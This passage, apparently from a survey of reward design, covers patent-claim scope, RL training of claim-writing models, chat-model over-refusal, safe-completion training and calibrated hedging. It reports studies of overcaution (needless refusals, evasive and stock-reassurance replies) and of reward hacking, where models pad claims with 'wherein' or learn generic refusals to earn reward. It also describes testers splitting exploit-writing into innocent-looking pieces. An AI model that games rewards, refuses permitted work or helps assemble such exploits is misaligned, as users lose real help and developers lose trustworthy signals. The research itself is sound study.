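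They fitted the model to 55 million examiner decisions on 20 million claims from 2010 to 2015. To judge whether a claim was too broad, they converted its text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured its distance from every independent claim in earlier patents. The model also estimates the minimum distance for a valid claim. As a check, they confirmed that examiners more often reject claims that are close to earlier ones by this measure. The measure compares only text, and it ignores earlier inventions that appear in articles or products but not in patents.

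By this measure, more than 80% of claims start out too close to an earlier claim, although the average padding is only about 8%. About 7% of granted claims are still too close, and nearly one patent in five contains at least one of them. These estimates support the view that examination mostly removes overreach. They also show why the success rate of applications is a poor measure of how strict examiners are. About 70% of the applications in Matcham and Schankerman's data became patents, after an average of 2.4 rounds, but many of those patents covered less than the applicant first requested.

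The 7% figure covers only one kind of mistake. A lamp claim limited to three-axis accelerometers would be far enough from every earlier claim to count as a success, even though the inventor deserved more. In *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast episode about the same research, Phillips and Schankerman (2026) estimate the opposite mistake, finding that about a third of abandoned applications contain at least one valid claim that the inventor lost. Schankerman argues that public debate neglects these losses because people can point to a bad patent but not to an invention that never received protection. The estimate counts only whole claims, so it leaves out the scope applicants lost by narrowing the claims they kept too much.

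Applicants who expect to narrow their claims have a reason to pad them at first, and examiners who expect padding have a reason to demand cuts. US applicants can keep returning after a rejection if they pay, so they lose little beyond fees and time by claiming too much at first. When Matcham and Schankerman used their model to simulate a limit of one round, applicants padded less, and the net social cost of examination fell by 45% from an estimated $25.5 billion for each year's applications. That cost includes both bad grants and wrongly lost claims. The system also depends heavily on examiners' sense of duty, since removing it in another simulation quadrupled the number of invalid grants.

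### Training a model to write allowable claims

Human applicants narrow their claims reluctantly, but a model trained only to get claims allowed has no incentive to keep them broad unless its developer adds one to the reward.

In *InstructPatentGPT*, Lee (2024) treated patent examination as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lee took a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on patents, fine-tuned it on the first claims of AI-related patents and patent applications, and then tried several rewards.

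The simplest reward for narrowness gave a claim one point for each use of "wherein", "whereby", "where" or "when", words that often introduce limitations. The score did not depend on an examiner, earlier documents or a description of the invention. Lee chose this reward to test whether training could control a claim's scope, and warned that a good claim should have neither too many limiting terms nor too few.

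The model learned to add limiting terms such as "wherein". After 454 training steps, one sample contained 3 of them and still read fairly well. After 3,699 steps, a sample contained 173. By step 4,500 the model had collapsed, and the sample Lee inspected then earned no reward. Lee couldn't explain the collapse, but the earlier rise is understandable because the reward had no upper limit and didn't require the clauses to make sense, so the model could always earn more by adding another "wherein".

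Lee then combined the word count with a reward for length, under a cap of 1,024 characters. A claim that ended within the cap earned one point, plus up to one more for its length. One extra "wherein" therefore earned as much as lengthening an almost empty claim to the cap. The model stayed within the cap but used more and more limiting terms, and eventually broke down again.

These experiments show what happens when a developer rewards a sign of narrowness directly. Optimizing for an examiner's approval might not produce the same result, because an examiner would reject an incoherent claim however many limitations it had.

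In another experiment, which came closer to training on approval, Lee trained a small model to tell the first claims of granted patents from those of published applications, and used its output as the reward. The applications seem to have been mostly earlier versions of the same patents. A reward model trained on such examples can learn what claims look like after amendment without learning why the examiner accepted them. Length is an obvious clue, since granted claims in the machine-learning data averaged 1,359 characters and application claims averaged 864.

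Lee ran this experiment in eight technical fields, where the reward model classified between 70% and 77% of test claims correctly. In every field, training raised the share of generated claims that the reward model classified as granted, for example from 55% to 71% in machine learning and from 52% to 84% in natural language processing. The claims became slightly longer, but the number of limiting terms stayed about the same. So the learned approval signal narrowed the claims much less than the word count did, at least over 10,000 training steps.

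Lee points out that the higher scores don't mean a patent office would allow more of these claims. The reward model was never given the earlier documents that an examiner would compare with a claim. In the samples Lee read, training sometimes improved the text and sometimes made it worse.

Training can also push claims in the other direction. *PatentGRPO* (Lee, 2025) used group-relative policy optimization, the method described in the first section, to train a model to write dependent claims. Separate rewards favoured longer, shorter and medium-length claims, and the model learned to produce each kind. The reward for short claims needed a minimum length of 100 characters, or a quarter of the length of the patent's first claim, to prevent answers so brief that they had almost no content.

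A short dependent claim also doesn't make a patent broader, because it still includes all the limitations of the claim it refers to. In these experiments, Lee controlled the length of the text but not the scope of the patent.

### When shorter text covers less

The total length of a patent's claims can be misleading. *ClaimBrush* (Kawano, Nonaka and Yoshino, 2024) collected 2.2 million Japanese patents with their claims before and after examination. Among patents whose applicants amended the claims after an objection, the full set of claims became 15% shorter on average, mainly because applicants dropped or merged claims. The number of claims fell by 28%, and those that remained were longer on average, so the shorter total does not contradict the American result.

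In one example, an application for a game machine originally had three short claims: a decorative board with an engraved code, a game board made from it, and a game machine containing the game board. After the objections, the applicant replaced all three with a single long claim to a game machine. The new claim required a board made by steps that included attaching one code, engraving another, checking that they matched, and cutting away part of the board. A decorative board sold on its own would have met the original first claim, but it wouldn't literally meet the new one.

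In nearly 36,000 cases, the patent was granted with its claims unchanged despite the examiner's objections, which Kawano and colleagues attribute to successful arguments by the applicant. These cases make up about 3% of the granted patents with recorded objections. Amendment is the usual response, although that share leaves out applicants who argued, lost and abandoned their applications.

Kawano and colleagues used the before-and-after pairs to train models that rewrite claims. They trained a separate model to predict whether an examiner would accept a rewritten claim, given the earlier patents the examiner had cited. Tuning the rewriting models on these predictions improved their performance in the team's tests. Because the predictions take the cited patents into account, they are a better-informed signal than the output of Lee's granted-or-not classifier.

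The predictor still can't show how much scope a claim should keep. If it predicts that an examiner would accept both "accelerometer" and "three-axis accelerometer", that prediction gives no reason to prefer the broader wording. If it gives the narrower wording a slightly higher probability of acceptance, tuning will steer the model towards it. The human examples partly offset this, because the applicants who wrote them wanted to keep their claims broad. But a model that imitates those applicants will also learn from the ones who gave up too much scope.

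### Putting scope into the score

Yu, Liang and Hu (2025) tried to include scope in the reward in *ToC* (Tree of Claims). Their system searches through sequences of small edits, such as adding a limitation, removing an element or replacing a word. One language model proposes the edits, and another acts as an examiner, judging whether earlier documents disclose each part of the claim. The system scores the resulting claims and spends more time on the promising sequences.

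The reward for a revised claim is

$$R = 1.0\,C - 0.5\,S + 1.5\,N + 0.8\,K - 0.3\,U$$

*C* rewards edits that turn a disclosed part of the claim into an undisclosed one. *S* is the penalty for unnecessary narrowing, *N* measures how innovative the simulated examiner considers the changes, *K* combines legal readability with technical coherence, and *U* measures uncertainty.

Novelty counts three times as much as scope. Suppose a new limitation raises *N* by 0.2 and *S* by 0.5, with everything else unchanged. The claim gains 0.30 for novelty and loses 0.25 for scope, so the search selects the narrower version. Any penalty that is added to the other terms of a reward has this weakness, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

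Yu and colleagues' case study seems to contain such a trade-off. The original claim covers an image-processing system whose processor receives an image and applies a filter. The first edit adds adaptive contrast enhancement, and the simulated examiner finds that no earlier document discloses it. The editor then replaces one word and limits the enhancement to working "only on grayscale images". The stated purpose is to strengthen the distinction from earlier work, but like "three-axis", this limitation guards against an objection that nobody had raised. The final claim passes the disclosure check, but a competitor could avoid it by enhancing colour images.

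The system was tested with five language models on 500 claims. With GPT-4o, its overall score was 0.701, compared with 0.647 when the same model revised claims without the search or any examples. The scope penalty was slightly lower, at 0.389 instead of 0.417. The penalty fell by a similar amount for all five models, but each difference was smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 0.05.

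These scores largely repeat the terms of the reward that guided the search. A system that searches for high values of *N* should reach a higher *N* than one that doesn't search. The result shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the claims would be more valuable to an inventor or more acceptable to a real examiner.

Yu and colleagues also asked five patent specialists to compare revised claims with the original drafts. Where earlier documents were available, the specialists preferred the revisions about two-thirds of the time. This is better evidence because the specialists were not part of the search. But examiners had rejected most of the applications in the dataset, so the originals were a weak comparison. The specialists' scoring guide also focused on novelty, legal robustness and technical coherence, and had no separate score for keeping the claim broad.

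To learn whether the scope penalty works, someone would have to compare the claims the system produces with and without it. Yu and colleagues tested the effects of removing the control on uncertainty, the method for limiting the number of edits, or the cooperation between editor and examiner. None of these tests isolates the penalty, so the effects of having it and of making it larger remain unknown.

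Human ratings don't automatically fill this gap. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*, Jiang, Scherz and Goetz (2025) assembled 1,228 expert comparisons of generated claims. The experts judged whether claims included all the important features of the invention, used clear and consistent language, and connected the features correctly. They also gave an overall judgement, but didn't rate breadth separately. Rewarding completeness can even reduce breadth, because another relevant feature, which usually adds content to an ordinary answer, narrows what an independent claim covers.

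In *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection*, Leo, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how language models amend rejected claims and included a separate measure of scope. They collected 7,385 US cases that had gone to appeal, each with the claim before and after amendment, the examiner's objection and the earlier documents cited. Four models wrote amendments for 100 of the cases. The scope measure compares the noun phrases in the new claim with those at the core of the original invention, and a score of 1 means a complete match. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 0.89, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.74.

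In one part of the test, each prompt included one of four drafting hints: make a minimal amendment, preserve scope, avoid unnecessary narrowing, or focus only on novelty. The hints barely changed the scope scores. GPT-4o-mini's average score changed the most, rising by 0.028, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 0.002. But Leo and colleagues report the results for all four hints together, and the effect of telling a model to focus only on novelty could easily cancel out the effect of telling it to preserve scope. The result doesn't show that asking a model to keep a claim broad is useless.

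Claude Sonnet 4 changed about 60% as much text as the applicants had in their actual amendments, and GPT-4o-mini changed nearly 150% as much. When applicants modified a claim, the median edit affected only about 7% of its characters. A larger rewrite creates more opportunities to narrow a claim by accident, but it could also broaden the claim by removing a limitation.

Leo and colleagues didn't test whether an examiner would allow the amendments, so their results can't show how much scope the models gave up for a better chance of approval. One attorney checked ten cases and agreed with the direction of the automatic scores, and a larger check by attorneys is planned. The scope measure is good at detecting amendments that replace the invention with something else. In one case, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.07 when standard patent phrases overwrote the core of the claim. The measure is less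 suited to detecting small changes that give up important coverage. "Accelerometer" and "three-axis accelerometer" are each one noun phrase, so the two versions of the bicycle lamp claim would probably get almost the same score, even though only one covers the rival's lamp.

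## Why do chat models refuse harmless requests, and what reduces it?

A patent applicant who narrows a claim usually keeps some protection, but a chatbot that flatly refuses a request gives the user almost nothing. Many needless refusals come from training models on checks that look only for harm, which a refusal passes easily. (Models also abstain when they don't know an answer, which is a separate problem.)

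### How raters encouraged evasive answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two, so that training could steer the model away from it. The two goals conflicted enough that a reward model trained on one set did worse than chance on the other.

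Bai and colleagues trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the resulting models tended to overdo harmlessness. Some recommended therapy or professional help in reply to questions that were only vaguely sensitive. Part of the problem was that the crowdworkers' comparisons showed which replies to avoid but contained few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. A model can learn to say "I can't answer that" much more easily than it can learn to explain thoughtfully what is wrong with the request.

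A second Anthropic paper from the same year, *Constitutional AI*, added that crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. A model trained on their judgments could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

*Constitutional AI* aimed to train a model that was harmless without being evasive. The model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on these rewrites. Then, during reinforcement learning, a model instead of people judged which of two answers was more harmless, using similar principles. When people compared the finished models, Anthropic asked them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

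The new models explained their objections more often, but overtrained versions added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful requests, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This resembles the empty reassurance in the dizziness example, and it arose even though Anthropic had set out to remove evasiveness.

### How often models refuse needlessly

To measure over-refusal, researchers need harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests.

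OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test of this kind. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. Among the models tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too.

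Newer chat models refuse harmless requests far less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and on harmful requests in the same areas. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt (standing instructions) it uses on claude.ai.

| Model | Needless refusals, model alone | Needless refusals, claude.ai | Harmless replies to harmful requests, model alone | Harmless replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
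|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Anthropic used its own prompts, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Llama 2's 38%, but they leave little room for improvement on this test.

The system prompt makes every model in the table both safer and more likely to refuse needlessly. For Fable 5.1, it cuts the share of harmful requests that the model assists from about 5.3% to 0.5%, and raises needless refusals from zero to about 1 in 300. Suppose 10,000 people ask about sensitive topics and 100 of them want something harmful. The system prompt would then prevent about 5 harmful replies and cause about 34 needless refusals. Whether that trade is good depends on whether the harmful replies would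 have been dangerous or only borderline. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative. It counted many replies about illegal drugs as harmful because they described a procedure, even though they discouraged drug use.

Tests of models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer show the trade-off more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with security work that was legitimate or *dual-use* (having both legitimate and harmful uses) more often than the other models tested, but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, but also refused more legitimate ones.

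OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A model can reduce both kinds of error by getting better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

However, over-refusal rates don't measure how useful a model's answers are. Anthropic counts the share of harmless prompts with which the model "declined to engage". A model that answered the dizziness question only by advising the user to stand up slowly would have engaged with it, so a model could score 0% and still give many answers that say too little.

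### Filters outside the model

Anthropic's rates also leave out the filters it runs alongside its models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, these filters sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company tuned the filters conservatively and that they sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

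The average hides large differences between users. A novelist might never have noticed filters that made the model almost unusable for a biologist's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* includes results from two companies that test AI models. Artificial Analysis found that the filters handed over roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

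This kind of refusal comes from a filter rather than the policy's training, so retraining the policy won't remove it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules that define blocked content, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and asked experts to comment. The company then created new training data from the rules and retrained the filter, which now blocks many fewer harmless biology requests. In September, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would still block some benign work, though they made fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch.

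### Rewards that ignore the answer

The policy's own refusals depend heavily on the details of the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images and text. Each item paired an image with a question, and the model was supposed to answer harmless items and refuse risky ones.

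The simplest reward used each item's risk label, which the model didn't see, and searched the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". It didn't check whether an answer was correct or relevant to the image.

| Item | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward seems to discourage needless refusals, since refusing a harmless item costs points. But a model is often unsure which kind of item it has. If *p* is the chance that an item is risky and the rest are harmless, refusing earns more on average when

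$$3p - 1.5(1 - p) > -3p + 1.5(1 - p)$$

which means whenever *p* is above one third. The model should therefore refuse an item that is probably harmless if it has, say, a 40% chance of being risky.

The training data made the problem worse. The basic set had 415 harmless items and 234 risky ones (36%). A model that learned nothing about the images would score higher by refusing everything (about +0.12 points per item) than by answering everything (about −0.12). When Yao and colleagues added 260 ambiguous items, the advantage of refusing everything grew from about 0.24 points per item to about 0.73.

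Even when a model answered, it could score higher by saying less. All the rewards in this series deducted 0.01 points per word and added 0.1 for replies longer than five words. Under the simplest reward, a six-word reply to a harmless item could earn 1.54 points without containing anything useful, while a careful 100-word answer would earn 0.60.

A second reward also compared the reply with a reference answer. It stopped rewarding refusals of ambiguous items, then halved the points for refusing or answering. It also added up to 3 points for using the reference's words, with 1.5 points for a reply that contained a quarter of them. Useful content now raised the score, and a refusal missed most of that bonus whenever the reference was a full answer.

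A third reward added credit for mentioning things on a list of what the image showed, and a penalty for words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference. A much larger model then judged how often each trained model was reward hacking, which included needless refusals, generic answers and stock phrases, but not correct refusals of risky items.

| Parameters | Refusal check only | With reference answer | With reference answer and image words |
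|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing replies with a reference answer reduced reward hacking at every model size. Larger models also hacked less, but even with 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the simplest reward gave worse replies than it had before reinforcement learning 55% of the time. With the reference answer, 26% of replies were worse, although the average reply improved slightly.

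Ambiguous items raised the hacking rate under all three rewards. With the simplest reward, the smallest model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%, and Yao and colleagues also found more refusals, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Adding image words made things slightly worse, probably because a reply could earn the credit by naming objects without using them to answer the question. The penalty may also have discouraged correct details that were missing from the lists. In a separate test on chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word matching with a model that judged whether the reply fitted the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both the task and the check, so it can't separate their effects.

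The same study also included a stress test with a reward based only on wording. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. With the training algorithm GRPO, the judge classified about half the replies as hacking. With another algorithm, RLOO, it classified about two-thirds as hacking, and up to 86% of replies to harmless prompts became worse. No developer would use this reward in a real product, but the test shows that the training algorithm affects how quickly a model learns to exploit a bad reward.

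### Safe-completions

OpenAI's older safety training also taught models to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this went wrong with a technical question about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 gave a detailed answer when the question sounded neutral and a one-line refusal when it sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The model could therefore have helped someone dangerous who phrased the question neutrally, or turned away a professional whose wording sounded suspicious.

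For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced *safe-completion* training, which concentrates on whether the output is safe. Its first stage teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response:

- A *direct answer* deals fully with a harmless request.
- A *safe-completion* gives high-level guidance, without operational detail, when the policy restricts a topic but doesn't forbid it.
- A *refusal with redirection* declines, briefly explains why, and suggests constructive alternatives.

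To create training examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that category of request. It records the model's reasoning and answer, and uses a judge to discard unsafe answers. It then trains a new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so the new model has to learn to apply the policy without being shown it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models. One gives a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

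$$r = h \times s$$

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The policy had been based on whether a user seemed to want instructions, and is now based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. Under the new rule, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide.

The table applies the formula to a question about how thieves steal cars. The scores are invented.

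| Response | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A reminder that theft is illegal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| A broad overview, with precautions for owners | 1 | 0.7 | **0.70** |
| The same overview with some borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A complete practical guide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores close to zero, whereas an average of the two scores would have given it more than 0.5. The complete guide scores zero however useful it is. Adding borderline detail to the overview makes it more helpful, but the loss in safety outweighs the gain, so the safe partial answer scores highest.

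In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two products differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about safe-completions.

Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, roughly two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automatic graders labelled each response safe or unsafe, rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, and sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

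| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness, controlled | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 | Helpfulness, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 percentage points | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Up more than 1 point | Up 10 percentage points | Much higher |

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the older model had usually been right not to comply. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose only slightly on benign prompts, which matter most for over-refusal. Legitimate users may have benefited somewhat more than this suggests, because the intent grader tended to label too many prompts malicious, including some that were arguably dual-use.

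People also compared the models' responses to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one more helpful 30% of the time. The results were similar when they compared GPT-5 with o3: they found GPT-5's response more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

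The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that has learned to give partial answers will often leave out the most dangerous details even when it misjudges a request.

### Can redirection become another empty answer?

A response can get a high helpfulness score by helping directly with the user's task or by helping indirectly, such as by clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting safer alternatives. A model could therefore still score well by politely declining the task and offering a few generalities.

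Suppose someone has locked their keys in their own car and asks how to get in. A full answer is completely helpful (*h* = 1), so its reward equals its safety score. Advice to call a locksmith is completely safe (*s* = 1), so its reward equals its helpfulness score. If the helpfulness model gives this indirect help 0.7, the full answer earns more reward only if its safety score is above 0.7. If the safety model gives the full answer 0.6 because it resembles advice for thieves, training will push the policy to suggest a locksmith instead. The higher the helpfulness model scores indirect help, the smaller the safety penalty needed to push the policy away from a full answer.

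Removing the credit for refusals would cause a different problem. If every refusal scored zero for helpfulness, a partly unsafe answer with *s* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.9 would score 0.18 overall, more than any refusal. Training would then encourage the policy to leak dangerous details on requests it ought to refuse. Some credit for a good refusal is necessary, but it should stay well below the credit for a proper answer to a harmless request.

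In one of OpenAI's own training examples, a user asks how to steal earbuds from a shop. The recommended reply declines, mentions the legal consequences, and suggests saving up to buy a pair. This redirection contains little useful information, which is fine here because refusing is correct, but the same kind of reply to a harmless question would be nearly worthless.

The graders' scale gives some idea of how much content the new responses had. A bare refusal gets 1. Safety education or general advice on well-being gets 2, even though it does nothing for the stated task. A partial answer or a concrete alternative that advances the user's goal gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. Yuan and colleagues report average scores by intent, not how many responses received each score, and very different distributions can produce the same average. If a model starts with nothing but bare refusals, its average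 rises by one point whether every refusal becomes a general safety message or half become partial answers and the rest don't change.

The lowest possible average is 1, so a gain of more than one point on malicious prompts must have brought the new average above 2. At least some responses therefore contained partial answers or concrete alternatives. It is unclear how many did, and the human comparisons can't be used to determine this, since a reader may well find a polite generality more helpful than "I can't help with that."

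The helpfulness averages also exclude every response that the graders labelled unsafe. Under OpenAI's policy, o3's detailed answer about fireworks was unsafe, so its usefulness to a professional wouldn't count. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, but it pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers, which could score a 3. The results might therefore record a success for GPT-5 but not the professional's loss of a complete answer. The human reviewers compared both responses whether or not they were safe, so their preference for safe-completions is stronger evidence about helpfulness.

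### When refusing is worth the cost

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything. Always finding something to offer also has risks, because a response that is safe on its own can contribute to harm when someone combines it with other responses.

Outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1 broke the work of writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) into innocent-looking pieces, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Anthropic reports that six of their ten sessions produced no working exploit. In three of the others, a weaker model assembled one from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided, so the added danger may have been small. Still, scoring each response's safety separately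 would miss this kind of misuse.

Whether a model should answer fully, answer partly or refuse depends on who is likely to be asking and how much harm the answer could do. Suppose refusing is worth 0, and a full answer is worth 1 to an honest user but does 9 units of harm when a dishonest user receives it. If 20% of the people asking are dishonest, the full answer has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so refusing is better. But a partial answer that is worth 0.6 to an honest user and does only 1 unit of harm has an expected value of 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28, so it is better than refusing. If 50% are dishonest, the partial answer's expected value falls to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the model should refuse.

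Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and is used in training, recommends similar reasoning. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage or would bring large benefits.

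The constitution also states that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. It treats excessive caution as a risk as real as causing harm, while accepting that refusing is sometimes justified despite its downsides. Its examples of failure include citing unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, lecturing people who didn't ask for moral advice, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It says the model should be open about declining all or part of a task, and it counts giving a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it is the model's best as dishonest.

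## When is hedging honest, and when does it only avoid being marked wrong?

The refusals in the previous section came from worries about harm. A model can also hold back because it is unsure of the facts, and then it is honest to hedge ("it may be low blood pressure") or abstain ("I don't know"). But if hedged answers draw fewer objections in training, a model can learn to hedge everything, including what it gets right nearly every time.

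### Does the hedge vary with how often the model is right?

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely should be correct. Words like "possibly" are vaguer than percentages, but answers that include "possibly" should still be wrong more often than answers that don't.

A single answer can't show whether a hedge is honest. The "may" in "Dehydration may be the cause" could reflect real doubt, or the model could be hedging every answer. To find out, an evaluator has to collect many answers and compare how often the hedged and unhedged ones are right.

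| Model | Number of hedged answers | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything | 100 | 60% | No such answers |
| Hedges at random | 50 | 60% | 60% |
| Hedges when unsure | 50 | 30% | 90% |

Only the model that hedges when it is unsure helps the user decide which answers to check. The other two models could drop their hedges without any loss to the user, although hedging might still protect them from a reviewer who marks down confident mistakes.

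Calibration alone doesn't rule out an empty hedge. A model that is right 60% of the time and adds "I'm 60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore use *AUROC* alongside *expected calibration error*. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model that always says 60% has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

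### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Many tests encourage models to hedge too little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such errors persist partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

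If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even guessing a random day of the year, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than an honest "I don't know". If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will rank higher than the one that abstains when unsure.

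Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, but it might still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is above zero only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. To make a chosen confidence *t* the break-even point, the evaluator sets *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

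$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, and the same model would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should answer.

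The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gets 100 questions and is 95% sure on 20 of them, 80% sure on 40, 60% sure on 20 and 20% sure on 20. A right answer is worth 1 unit to the user. The last two columns give the total value to the user when a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm and when it does 9.

| Threshold *t* | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Value, harm of 1 | Value, harm of 9 |
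|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 34 | −230 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 17 | 20 | **46** | −90 |
| 0.75 | 51 | 9 | 40 | 42 | −30 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 18 | **10** |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, 95% of the answers the model gives are right, but the user loses 44 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones. That threshold is the best policy if each mistake does 9 units of harm, but if each does only 1, the user would be better off with a model that guessed every time.

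Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal, but they think it impractical because the harm differs between tasks and users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a single model can be bold or cautious as required. A model trained with one unstated threshold would apply the same caution to a pub quiz and a drug dose. With stated thresholds, evaluators could test what the paper calls *behavioral calibration* by changing the threshold and checking that the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds it.

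### Training a model to abstain

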